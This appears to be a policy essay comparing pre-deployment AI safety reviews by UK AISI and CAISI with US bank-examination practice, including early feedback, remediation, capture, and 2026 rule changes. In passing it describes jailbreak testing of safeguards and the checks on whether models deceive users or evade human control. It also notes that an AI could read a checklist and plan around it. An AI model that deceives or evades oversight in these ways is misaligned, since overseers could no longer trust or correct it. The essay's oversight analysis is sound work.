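# No-surprises pre-deployment AI safety reviews: early feedback, remediation and regulatory capture

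## What a pre-deployment review is and what "no surprises" means

In a pre-deployment review, evaluators from outside the team that built a new AI model test it and its safeguards before the model is released. These evaluators work for government institutes and independent organizations.

Bank examiners discuss problems with a bank's managers throughout an examination, so that the final written report contains nothing the managers have not already heard. AI evaluators might adopt the same practice. Under this no-surprises norm, a developer would hear every material criticism before it appears in a formal finding, meaning a written conclusion that the evaluator stands behind and that may have consequences. Hearing about a weakness early gives the developer more time to fix it, but also more time to talk the evaluator out of reporting it. The case for or against the norm depends largely on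 how often each of these happens.

### Who builds the models, who tests them and for what

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Only a handful of companies can afford to build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a federal law from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover only developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have begun a training run of at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Only the largest training runs reach 10^26 operations today.

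Developers test their own models first. The main government evaluators outside the companies are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Small independent groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce also test models. Evaluators that depend on developers for access have a reason to stay on good terms with them. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes the independent groups as surviving on whatever access they can negotiate, and the governments' position is not much stronger. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme in which a developer may give the US government up to 30 days with a model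 before other trusted partners receive it, and it expressly creates no licensing requirement. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies might keep new models from UK AISI.

In a review, evaluators examine a model's dangerous abilities, its safeguards and its conduct. They test whether it can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. For these tests they may ask for a version without safeguards, so that trained refusals don't hide what the model can do. They test the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or disguising a request so that the model gives help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a broad range of forbidden requests. When studying conduct, evaluators look at, for instance, whether the model deceives its users or evades human control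 when it works unattended.

A finding combines an observation with a judgment. For example, evaluators might see a model complete a simulated break-in that puts it past the hacking threshold in the developer's own safety policy, and conclude that the developer needs stronger safeguards before release. A finding is preliminary while the developer can still check it, correct it or get it withdrawn. Remediation means fixing the problem a finding describes, which takes more than passing the test that revealed it. If a developer blocks only the exact wording of a jailbreak, the model passes the test, but a user may still get through with different wording.

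Remediation can take weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic had postponed a release to build better protections against unauthorized hacking, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if progress by January fell short. If a developer first learns of a problem that size from a report two days before launch, it must either release the model with a known weakness or delay the launch.

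### Four things that can surprise a developer

A developer can be surprised by the standard an evaluator applies, the facts it finds, the conclusion it draws or when the finding becomes public. Talking during the review helps prevent some of these surprises but does little about others.

A dispute in June 2026 involved all four kinds of surprise. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off all its customers. The dispute shows the differences between the kinds of surprise unusually clearly, though it doesn't test the no-surprises norm, because the order came after release and outside any pre-deployment review.

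Under Executive Order 14409, officials measure a model's hacking ability against a classified benchmark and a threshold that they also set, and they share assessments with developers "as appropriate". Dean Ball, a policy writer, complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a model cleared, and that even the administration did not seem to know. The White House finalized its testing framework in August but had still not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Talking with developers during a review does little to resolve this uncertainty unless evaluators are free to explain the standard they are using. Publishing the standard beforehand would do more, at least where disclosure does not itself help attackers or let developers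 train for the test.

Evaluators cannot warn a developer about an attack they have not found, whatever the rules on sharing findings. Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive* reports that, according to Anthropic, its own teams, the US government, the UK institute and third parties had all attacked the model before launch and none had found a universal jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then told White House officials that researchers had found a way past the model's guardrails, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Early contact is most useful when evaluators do have a result, because they can demonstrate the attack the same afternoon and the developer can reproduce it or point out that they tested an outdated version.

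Anthropic also disputed the government's conclusion. After reviewing a demonstration, the company said the technique had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It argued, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*, that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of a future inspection regime, describes a calmer dispute of the same kind. Government evaluators with better tools get a model past a hacking threshold that the company's own tests had placed it just below. The company thinks its existing precautions are enough, and the evaluators disagree. The examiner in charge sends a findings letter, and the company has seven days to respond with a plan. Early discussion would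 warn such a company of the disagreement but would not settle it, and an evaluator who keeps talking until both sides agree is negotiating the finding.

The remaining source of surprise is timing. A company can know the standard, the facts and the conclusion and still not know whether the evaluator will publish next week or next quarter. Daily Sabah put Anthropic's reported deadline at 90 minutes. A timetable deals with this kind of surprise better than candor does. In the fictional regime, the company gives 45 days' notice before it uses a new model internally, and the evaluators have 30 days to test it. An evaluator could also avoid surprising developers by publishing nothing, but then outsiders could not tell whether its findings led to anything. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and Congress began asking why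 in August.

Read strictly, the no-surprises norm covers only the facts and conclusions the evaluator already holds. It also binds only the evaluator, so a promise of early warning from CAISI would not have stopped another part of the government from acting on a tip.

Surprises can also hurt the government when testing is voluntary, because developers may stop cooperating. An anonymous cyber law expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* asked why a developer would cooperate in future if it believed that officials had taken drastic action based on inaccurate government tests. This is one person's guess about incentives, but it is plausible.

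### Why finance became the model

Many current proposals for overseeing AI borrow from finance, though not all from the same part of it. Thomas (2026) notes that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Google and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all favor a version of FINRA, the industry body that polices American brokers under federal oversight. In bank supervision, by contrast, public officials have continuing access to a firm's private information and wide discretion over how to respond to it.

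*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Peter Wills, argues for extending that arrangement to AI. Supervisors could gather information that a company does not publish by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing staff at any level. They could then use their judgment about how to respond, starting with informal guidance where that is enough and escalating where it is not to required changes, delayed launches or formal enforcement. A statute would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. At first supervisors might simply spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could hold up a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

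Wills gives several reasons for preferring discretion to fixed rules. The technology changes faster than legislators can write rules for it, and many of the most serious risks are still speculative, so a government needs to learn before it knows what to forbid. Discretion lets officials match the response to the problem. It also rewards openness, since a company that volunteers information can expect more lenient treatment. This last reason is the closest to the no-surprises norm. Wills does not argue for the norm by name, but a supervisor who begins with informal guidance will usually tell the company about a problem before writing it up.

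Wills's 2025 paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, where supervision could achieve it, and where the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion. The paper concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions.

Michael Bennett builds on Wills in an essay on the online forum LessWrong, adding two features to create what he calls dedicated continuous supervision. "Continuous" means a constant flow of information through frequent reports, regular meetings and unscheduled questions, with occasional deep investigations. "Dedicated" means that a team of officials gets to know one company well, as in 2014, when the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. This is expensive, but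 Bennett counts only three to six American companies at the AI frontier.

Bennett finds financial supervision more instructive for AI than nuclear regulation, even though nuclear power seems a more natural comparison for a technology that might cause a catastrophe, and US regulators keep inspectors at nuclear plants. The danger from nuclear power is somewhat concentrated in new plants and new designs, whereas banks change constantly and fail unpredictably. Large banks are also exceptionally opaque and have a long record of following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Officials can counter this by asking for something the bank did not expect. Financial supervisors can do almost all their work remotely. Bennett sees AI as similarly opaque and fast-moving, but is less sure that AI companies are as prone to gaming the rules.

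Bennett thinks the worst future risks may arise while a company develops a model and uses it internally, before anyone prepares a release, so a review tied to the launch date may come too late. The essay supports bank-style contact, but as part of a much larger system. Adopting the habit of early discussion does not give an AI evaluator a bank examiner's powers. If a bank ignores a friendly warning, its examiner can demand documents and begin enforcement, while an AI evaluator working by invitation may have to rely on persuasion.

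The comparison is loose in other ways too. Finance and nuclear power have agreed measures of risk, but AI has no consensus on how to measure a model's safety. Bennett sees this as another reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. The lack of consensus also gives a developer more room to contest an examiner's conclusion, because the examiner has less to cite in support of it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that a bank supervisor's authority stops at a border that AI development can cross, and that a checklist fails when an AI system can read it and plan around it.

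### The drawbacks, and what counts as capture

Wills and Bennett both acknowledge that supervision has drawbacks. Wills concedes that discretion can be arbitrary or biased, that companies may not know how to comply, that zealous supervisors could block useful products and that an agency holding many company secrets will attract hackers. Bennett adds that companies can evade supervision, because supervisors depend on the company to select and organize much of what they read, and employees can always talk privately. The essay responds that every kind of regulation suffers from evasion and that supervision suffers least because it has the most access. This seems like a correct but partial answer.

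It does not work for regulatory capture, and Bennett accepts that supervision tends to make capture worse. The term first referred to regulators who protected established firms from competition. It now covers any regulator that puts the interests of the firms it oversees above the public's, for example by enforcing rules too gently. Material capture works through jobs and money. An official who hopes to be hired by a company at several times a public salary has a reason not to offend it. Cultural capture can happen without that incentive, when officials who spend their days among a firm's staff, and perhaps admire them, come to share the firm's sense of which risks are serious and which complaints are pedantic. Supervisors are exposed to both because much of their work is confidential and depends on their judgment.

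Critics already have a similar worry about CAISI. ABC News reported fears that its findings could be "altered or muted" for the technology industry's benefit, after officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office. They fear political pressure from higher in government, which an evaluator could face without ever speaking to a developer. Reducing early contact with developers would therefore not remove every cause of lenient findings.

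Wills and Bennett reason from the features of an industry to the kind of oversight it needs, without measuring how well supervision works. Bennett also warns that politics may partly explain why the financial and nuclear regimes exist. Their case leaves open two possible effects of early feedback. If it improves remediation, developers who hear of problems during a review should fix more of them before release, and the fixes should hold up against tests the developers have never seen. If it softens conclusions, formal findings should come out later or milder than the preliminary findings behind them, with no new facts to explain the change. A single review could show both effects. A milder report does not prove softening by itself, since a developer who corrects an evaluator's honest mistake also makes the finding milder.

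## How bank examiners tell a bank what they have found

Three federal agencies examine American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve supervises other state-chartered banks and the holding companies that own banks. Examiners from all three discuss a problem with a bank's managers before writing it up, and they usually write it up before anyone considers a penalty.

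The FDIC's (2012) examination guide for community banks contains the idea behind the no-surprises norm almost word for word. The agency says that one benefit of open communication with examiners is that it "minimizes the likelihood of surprises at the conclusion of a bank examination". Because the guide is the agency's account of its own practice, written for the bankers it examines, it is better evidence of how examinations should go than of how they usually go.

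### From the first call to the exit meeting

According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, supervisors continuously monitor institutions with at least $100 billion in assets and typically examine each several times a year. A dedicated team follows each one all year, so managers may hear of a concern long before any particular examination ends. A smaller bank in satisfactory condition generally gets a new rating only every 12 to 18 months, so its examination has a clear beginning and end.

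At a community bank supervised by the FDIC, the process typically starts 45 days before the examiners begin work. The examiner in charge, who leads the team, contacts the chief executive to discuss what the team will look at and how long it will take. The bank then receives a list of the data, reports and policy manuals the examiners want. The bank can influence the result before anyone has reached a conclusion, because the information it volunteers helps determine where the examiners look. In one of the FDIC's examples, managers told the examiner in charge several weeks ahead about irregularities connected with an officer's resignation. The examiner met them a week before the team arrived, finished reviewing the matter early and ran a narrower examination. Early disclosure like this saves everyone time if the managers have disclosed everything relevant.

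During the examination, the chief executive and the examiner in charge meet several times to discuss progress and preliminary findings. Managers can ask questions, supply missing documents or argue that the examiners have misunderstood something. The FDIC makes the examiner in charge responsible for keeping managers informed and advises bankers to raise any disagreement early.

Another of the FDIC's examples shows why discussing a concern before the final report can be useful. An examiner in charge was worried about the structure of a bank's internal audit department. The managers considered hiring an outside firm, but they talked to the examiner first and, after hearing about existing guidance, expanded their own audit staff instead. The FDIC says this improved audit coverage. If the managers had learned of the concern only from the final report, they might have signed a contract with the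 outside firm and had to undo it. But an examiner who has helped a bank choose a remedy may later find it awkward to criticize it.

During these weeks, the examiner in charge can drop a mistaken criticism before it reaches a report, which is much easier than retracting it afterwards. But the conversations are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether an examiner dropped a criticism because the bank produced a missing document or because its managers were persistent.

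The on-site work ends with an exit meeting. The examiner in charge tells senior managers the team's conclusions, recommendations and proposed ratings, describes what the written report will contain, and confirms what the managers have promised to do. If the earlier meetings have worked, little of this is new to them. The examiners generally meet the board of directors afterward, so that the board doesn't hear the findings only from the managers responsible for the problems.

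At the FDIC, a field or regional office reviews the draft report after the exit meeting to check that its content is accurate, its findings agree with agency policy and its tone suits the bank's overall condition. This review helps keep findings consistent from one bank to another, but it also means that the final conclusions can differ from those the bank's managers heard at the meeting.

In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) told Federal Reserve staff that the criticisms in a written examination report should not differ materially from those given at the final exit meeting. An agency can comply by finishing its internal review before that meeting. It could also comply by holding the review afterward and changing nothing important, but that would defeat the purpose of the review.

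Under this principle, examiners should neither add a serious criticism after the exit meeting nor quietly drop one. A bank that wants a criticism removed therefore has to persuade the examiners before the meeting, while the findings are still provisional and leave the least record.

### The written report and what can follow it

After the internal review, the agency sends the report to the bank's board. The most important items in it are usually Matters Requiring Attention (MRAs), confidential written notices in which the agency tells a bank to correct a deficiency. The Federal Reserve expects each MRA to describe the deficiency clearly and explain what the bank would look like without that deficiency. It also issues Matters Requiring Immediate Attention, for more significant deficiencies that a bank must correct as a priority.

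MRAs are routine at large banks. At the end of 2025, the eight largest American banking groups had 121 outstanding notices of both kinds from the Federal Reserve, an average of about 15. Community banking organizations had 1,007, or about one for every three.

The bank also receives a rating. For most banks this is CAMELS, named after its components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Ratings are confidential too, so depositors and investors normally don't learn the score or the criticisms behind it.

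If a deficiency is serious enough, the agency can lower the bank's rating or begin an enforcement action. It can order the bank to stop a practice or impose daily fines, and the FDIC can end the bank's deposit insurance. Formal orders are generally public. By then the bank has usually heard the same criticism in conversation, at an exit meeting and in an MRA.

A bank that disagrees with a finding can take its complaint to the examiner in charge, that examiner's supervisor and the regional office. If it is still dissatisfied, it can appeal informally or formally. It can also call the FDIC's ombudsman at any point. The FDIC prohibits its staff from retaliating. The FDIC and the OCC have been revising their appeals procedures in 2026.

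All of these routes are for banks that think a finding is too harsh. Nobody else can appeal a finding that is too mild, because only the agency and the bank have seen it. Appeals therefore do not protect the public from lenient examiners.

### How informal observations disappeared and came back

Examiners often notice weaknesses too small for an MRA (matter requiring attention). They can mention these as nonbinding supervisory observations. For years, however, the Federal Reserve told its examiners not to use observations, under a letter to supervisory staff called SR 13-13. Examiners had to cite a minor weakness formally or leave it out of their findings. Banks could at least be sure that every finding required action.

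The policy began to change in October 2025, when Aiken and Williams (2025), in *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, told staff they could again make nonbinding observations and promised to amend SR 13-13. The version by Guynn and Williams, dated April 21, 2026, and published in May, repeats both the permission and the promise. Examiners have since begun to use observations.

Both statements put into practice the priorities of Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. Bowman had argued for more contact in May 2023, soon after three regional banks failed. "Due process requires formal engagement between examiners and the bank," she told an audience of bankers, as quoted in Reg Report's *Fed governor calls for closer communication with bankers* (2023). She argued that examiners with concerns should go to the bank directly and make sure they have all the facts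 before taking any action, including a downgrade.

The statements also say that examiners must write MRAs in specific language, and the April version calls for wording that a typical bank employee could understand. Examiners should answer a bank's questions promptly and invite its view on whether an MRA is justified at all. The bank can therefore contest the agency's judgment as well as ask how to comply, and examiners can learn from both conversations. But the April statement includes no instruction to record the bank's arguments or explain why a criticism was withdrawn, so a supervisor reviewing the case later could not easily tell whether the examiners had corrected an error or given in to the bank.

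The April statement added two provisions that affect the balance of power between banks and examiners. The Federal Reserve encourages a bank to report examiners who fail to follow the principles, either to the head of supervision at its regional Reserve Bank or to a senior official in Washington. This gives banks a remedy against an examiner who raises a new criticism after the exit meeting. It may also make examiners hesitate to raise criticisms that a bank is likely to resist.

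Under the other provision, if a bank itself identifies a deficiency serious enough for an MRA and promptly starts to fix it in a way that supervisors consider reasonable, they will presumptively treat it as an observation. Reporting the deficiency is not enough. This rewards banks for examining themselves closely and gives them less reason to hide what they find.

But the provision is hard to combine with early feedback. Suppose an examiner asks pointed questions about a bank's cash forecasts, and a week later the bank announces that it has found a flaw in them. The April statement does not explain who would count as having found the problem. An agency that wanted to give both early warnings and credit for self-discovery would need to record when its examiners first raised each concern.

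Guynn and Williams also told examiners to close MRAs faster. If a bank's internal auditors are effective and have checked a fix, examiners should normally rely on that check instead of repeating it. They should close the MRA as soon as the bank has fully fixed the deficiency, without testing whether the fix lasts, and issue a new MRA if the fix fails. Banks had some reason to complain about delay. Campbell (2026), in *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings*, reported that an inspector general had found staff taking several months to update their findings after banks had resolved the issues. The new instruction ends these paperwork delays, but it also ends the deliberate wait to see whether a fix lasts.

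In February 2026 the Federal Reserve began reviewing all its outstanding MRAs on safety and soundness against the new principles. By the end of March supervisors had closed some because banks had fixed the problems, and had closed others or downgraded them to observations because the deficiencies did not meet the new standard. The number of outstanding MRAs can therefore fall even if banks have not fixed the problems.

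Ratings have the same weakness as a measure of progress. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, up sharply from 2024. The Federal Reserve attributes the rise to its January 2026 change in the definition of "well managed".

The Federal Reserve updated the principles again on September 24, 2026. Its *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) describes the September version only as guidance on issues that the earlier statements did not address, so some details of the April rules may since have changed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) concluded that the April version on balance favored the banks, in both procedure and substance.

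### A higher bar for formal criticism

On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC made a similar change through a joint rule, which limits when their examiners may issue an MRA and defines "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal ground for many enforcement actions. Courts and agencies had used that phrase for decades, but no regulation had defined it. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, as Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) explains.

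The Federal Register text (2026) creates three levels of criticism for safety and soundness problems. The upper two levels apply only if the bank has departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, so a risky but prudent decision does not qualify. "Material harm" means harm to the bank's financial condition, such as its capital, earnings or access to cash, and damage to its reputation alone does not count. A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund also qualifies.

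| Level | When examiners may use it | What the bank must do | If the bank does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness falls short of the MRA standard | Nothing | Examiners may not issue an MRA for that reason alone, but the underlying facts can affect the rating |
| MRA | Material harm is a reasonable expectation under foreseeable conditions, or has already happened | Correct the deficiency | Inaction is not in itself an unsafe practice, but the agency can act if the conduct meets the enforcement standard |
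| Enforcement action for an unsafe or unsound practice | Material harm is likely, or has already happened | Obey the order | The agency can seek further penalties |

Examiners can also issue an MRA when a bank has broken a banking law, though the agencies intend to do so only for substantive violations, such as repeated breaches or self-dealing by insiders. On September 1 the OCC proposed another rule on MRAs for violations, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *Regulators Raise the Bar*.

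The Federal Reserve's April standard sets out a similar scale in different words. Its staff may issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) over a threat to safety and soundness if a deficiency would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances, or has already caused significant harm. An enforcement action for an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, where "abnormal" means substantially more than significant.

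The agencies said they made the change so that examiners and banks would concentrate on risks that could cause large losses or make a bank fail, and spend less time on policies, procedures and documentation. They also want banks to know in advance what will draw formal criticism. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) adds that examiners must tell a bank the basis for each MRA. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) notes that the OCC also published its internal manual on MRAs for the first time. A public manual may help a bank avoid surprises more than another meeting would.

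The OCC also considered cost. It expects to issue fewer MRAs to the 986 institutions it supervises, and estimates that they will probably save more than $100 million a year as a result on consultants, staff time, audits and new systems. The estimate reflects how much work MRAs create, but it doesn't show whether that work was worthwhile.

Opponents told the agencies that the new standards would make examiners act too late, because once serious harm is likely, officials may no longer have time to prevent it. They also warned that a test of likelihood would miss dangers that are improbable but disastrous. The agencies replied that the MRA standard is deliberately lower than the enforcement standard, and that "reasonably foreseeable" conditions need not be the most probable ones. In their view, examiners could have used the MRA standard in 2022 to cite a bank such as Silicon Valley Bank for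 its exposure to rising interest rates. This is a fair reply about what the rule permits, but it doesn't show that examiners will act that early, particularly when their agencies are telling them to issue fewer MRAs.

Some opponents also argued that poor policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble, so an examiner who waits for the financial risk itself has waited too long. The agencies replied that these commenters had not demonstrated the link and that it did not match their own supervisory experience. Their reply gave no figures for that experience, so neither side settled the question. The agencies still allowed examiners to mention weak procedures as observations, or to cite them formally if they meet the standard.

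Critics also feared that banks would neglect their controls to increase profits. The agencies replied mainly that they expect banks to operate prudently, which assumes much of what the critics doubted. The trade newspaper American Banker reported that the rule shifts more of the responsibility for managing downside risk to the banks (Sanneh, 2026, *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*).

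The OCC acknowledged that the narrower standard could delay the identification of risks, which could lead to higher costs, larger losses and, in extreme cases, bank failures. It judged this unlikely because examiners would concentrate on the most dangerous risks, and said the net effect would depend on its own policies and on how bank managers respond.

Despite a century of data on bank failures, the agencies refused to put a number on their standard because it would rest on subjective assumptions and give a false sense of precision. Some commenters had wanted "likely" to mean a probability of at least 51 percent, and others had proposed fixed thresholds for material harm. Examiners must instead rely on "objective facts and sound reasoning." The Federal Reserve is more willing to use numbers and is developing tests for significant harm. A loss that leaves a bank less than well capitalized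 would be enough to show such harm.

### What gives an informal remark its force

Sources disagree about whether even an MRA binds a bank. The American Action Forum, a think tank, calls MRAs nonbinding but influential. The OCC and the FDIC say a bank must take corrective action, but they accept that failing to do so is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. In practice, much of an MRA's force comes from the further action the same officials can take.

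Bank examiners have a legal right to examine banks. A bank cannot decline an examination because the last one went badly, and examiners can return to check whether it has dealt with a problem. They can also put pressure on a bank without going to court. The facts behind an informal observation can support a lower rating. Their agencies decide on applications to open branches, merge with other banks or return capital to shareholders, so a bank has good reason to care what its examiners think. The agencies can also issue orders, impose fines and threaten a bank's deposit insurance. A manager who hears an examiner say "you might want to look at this" over coffee knows about these powers.

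Examiners could evidently make formal criticisms, and thought them important, before they had most of their modern enforcement powers. When the agencies defended their authority to issue MRAs, they pointed out that examiners were already writing them in 1951. Congress did not give the agencies the power to issue cease-and-desist orders until 1966. But examiners already had a statutory right to inspect the banks. This suggests that guaranteed access may be the most important power for an AI evaluator to obtain, even if penalties come later or not at all.

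Most AI evaluators cannot lower a developer's rating or refuse its application. Unlike bank examiners, those in voluntary reviews also cannot count on being let in again after an unwelcome finding. The developer may still fix a weak safeguard because its engineers agree with the finding or because a public failure would embarrass it.

Evaluators need little legal authority to copy the timetable, the progress meetings, the exit meeting and the requirement that the report match what was said at that meeting. But these practices may not produce the same results without guaranteed access and some consequence for developers that ignore a serious finding.

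The August rule may soon provide evidence on this point from banking. Examiners at the OCC and the FDIC can no longer require a plan in response to an observation or track whether the bank acts on it. They can turn an observation into an MRA only if something changes at the bank or in its operating environment and the facts then meet the MRA standard. One commenter asked the agencies to let examiners escalate when a bank repeatedly ignores their observations, but the agencies refused, saying that such decisions belong to the bank. The rule took effect on November 2, 2026, so it is too early to know how many banks will keep acting on observations they are now free to ignore.

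## How AI evaluators pass findings to developers now

AI evaluators already talk to developers during testing. A developer usually hears about a problem first, because it supplied the model and its engineers are the people who can change it. The main difference from bank examinations is that most AI evaluators cannot issue written conclusions that the developer must answer, as a bank examiner can with a bank. At least one evaluator has needed a developer's approval to publish what it found.

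### The UK institute and its invitations

UK AISI is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but it has no legal right to access models and relies on developers' agreement. The institute said in its February 2024 description of its approach to evaluations that it was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article about its American counterpart, notes that UK AISI still lacks direct regulatory powers, although it passes its results to agencies that have them and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre.

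In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described working with UK AISI and CAISI to test successive versions of their safeguards. The testers reported weaknesses as they found them, the company made changes, and the testers tried again. OpenAI said it received more than a dozen reports from UK AISI on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. These exchanges resemble the progress meetings in a bank examination, but because the testing has no fixed length, there is no obvious last day on which to hold an exit meeting.

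The public learns some results from reports that UK AISI publishes and some from system cards, the documents that developers issue with new models to describe their tests and findings. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, since developers decide what goes into their system cards and CAISI may have reported its results in confidence.

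The British government has published broad memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but not the detailed terms on which UK AISI receives unreleased models. Those terms would show whether a developer gets only a factual-accuracy review, in which it can correct errors in a draft report but not change the conclusions, or can also hold the report back.

In the autumn of 2026, UK AISI's access came into doubt for reasons unrelated to its findings. The Trump administration had asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with the institute before release. Kelly's September report that the two companies might withhold models concerned the same dispute. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the US government.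 The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carries Reuters' account, adds that neither President Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to questions, so the evidence for the reversal is the Telegraph's reporting alone.

An AI developer, unlike a bank, can refuse its examiners access, and in this case a request from another government was enough to make that a real possibility. The episode also complicates the usual worry that evaluators will soften their findings to keep their access, because UK AISI could have lost access to models even if it had been lenient with developers.

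### CAISI and "voluntary product improvements"

CAISI's access also depends on agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It said then that it planned to work with the British institute to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced, unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. Officials from other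 agencies could join the testing, and they passed on comments through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists.

One stated purpose of the agreements is "driving voluntary product improvements", which makes CAISI's feedback resemble a bank examiner's supervisory observations. But the announcement sets no testing period, no deadline for telling a company the results, and no procedure for commenting on a draft. Later in May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements without explanation.

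The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. This lets CAISI use secret information about real threats, but it may leave a developer's engineers with only part of the result. An engineer who is told that a model can help with a certain kind of attack, but not how the testers got it to do so, will have trouble fixing the problem or challenging the finding. Bank examiners, by contrast, can show a bank's managers everything that supports a criticism of their bank.

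Because so much is left to habit, the arrangement depends on the people who run it, and they have changed often. In April, the White House removed a head of CAISI who had been in the job for four days. A successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. ABC News reported in November that CAISI still had no permanent leader, and that its $10 million annual budget was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. A small staff can report a weakness the day it finds one, but retesting after each repair takes more people.

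CAISI's technical conversations can also have little effect on what the government does. In the June dispute over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall met the company for technical talks the following Monday. Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which other officials and presidential advisers fought over among themselves. Two people familiar with CAISI's role told the publication that CAISI was continuing its testing as before. But nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI.

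### The halt to CAISI's public reports

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The Journal cited several people familiar with the matter.

Two members of Congress then wrote to the administration. In a letter of June 26, Senator Budd asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the commerce secretary to justify blocking the reports. Both letters relied on press coverage, so they show that the reported halt alarmed members of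 both parties but do not independently confirm it. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November is better confirmation because it stated the halt as fact. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

Despite the halt, CAISI and UK AISI posted a July assessment on NIST's website of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, though they called the assessment preliminary. In it, Khanna notes, the two institutes found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking during their tests. The earlier reports that Senator Budd praised also concerned a Chinese developer, DeepSeek. American developers that supply their models under an agreement get their results in private. The public has seen very few of those results since late 2024, when the British and American institutes published joint reports on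 one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

Bank examiners also work confidentially, but they have other ways to put pressure on a bank. CAISI never had those powers, and since June it has mostly been unable to use publicity either. A developer now risks little by ignoring CAISI's advice about a weakness, unless that weakness later causes trouble.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

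Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created a separate channel for hacking risks. Under the order, as published by the White House, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". While a model is still under development, its developer can ask the government whether it will qualify. If it does, the developer can offer the government a period of early access. The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners who receive the model next, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses first.

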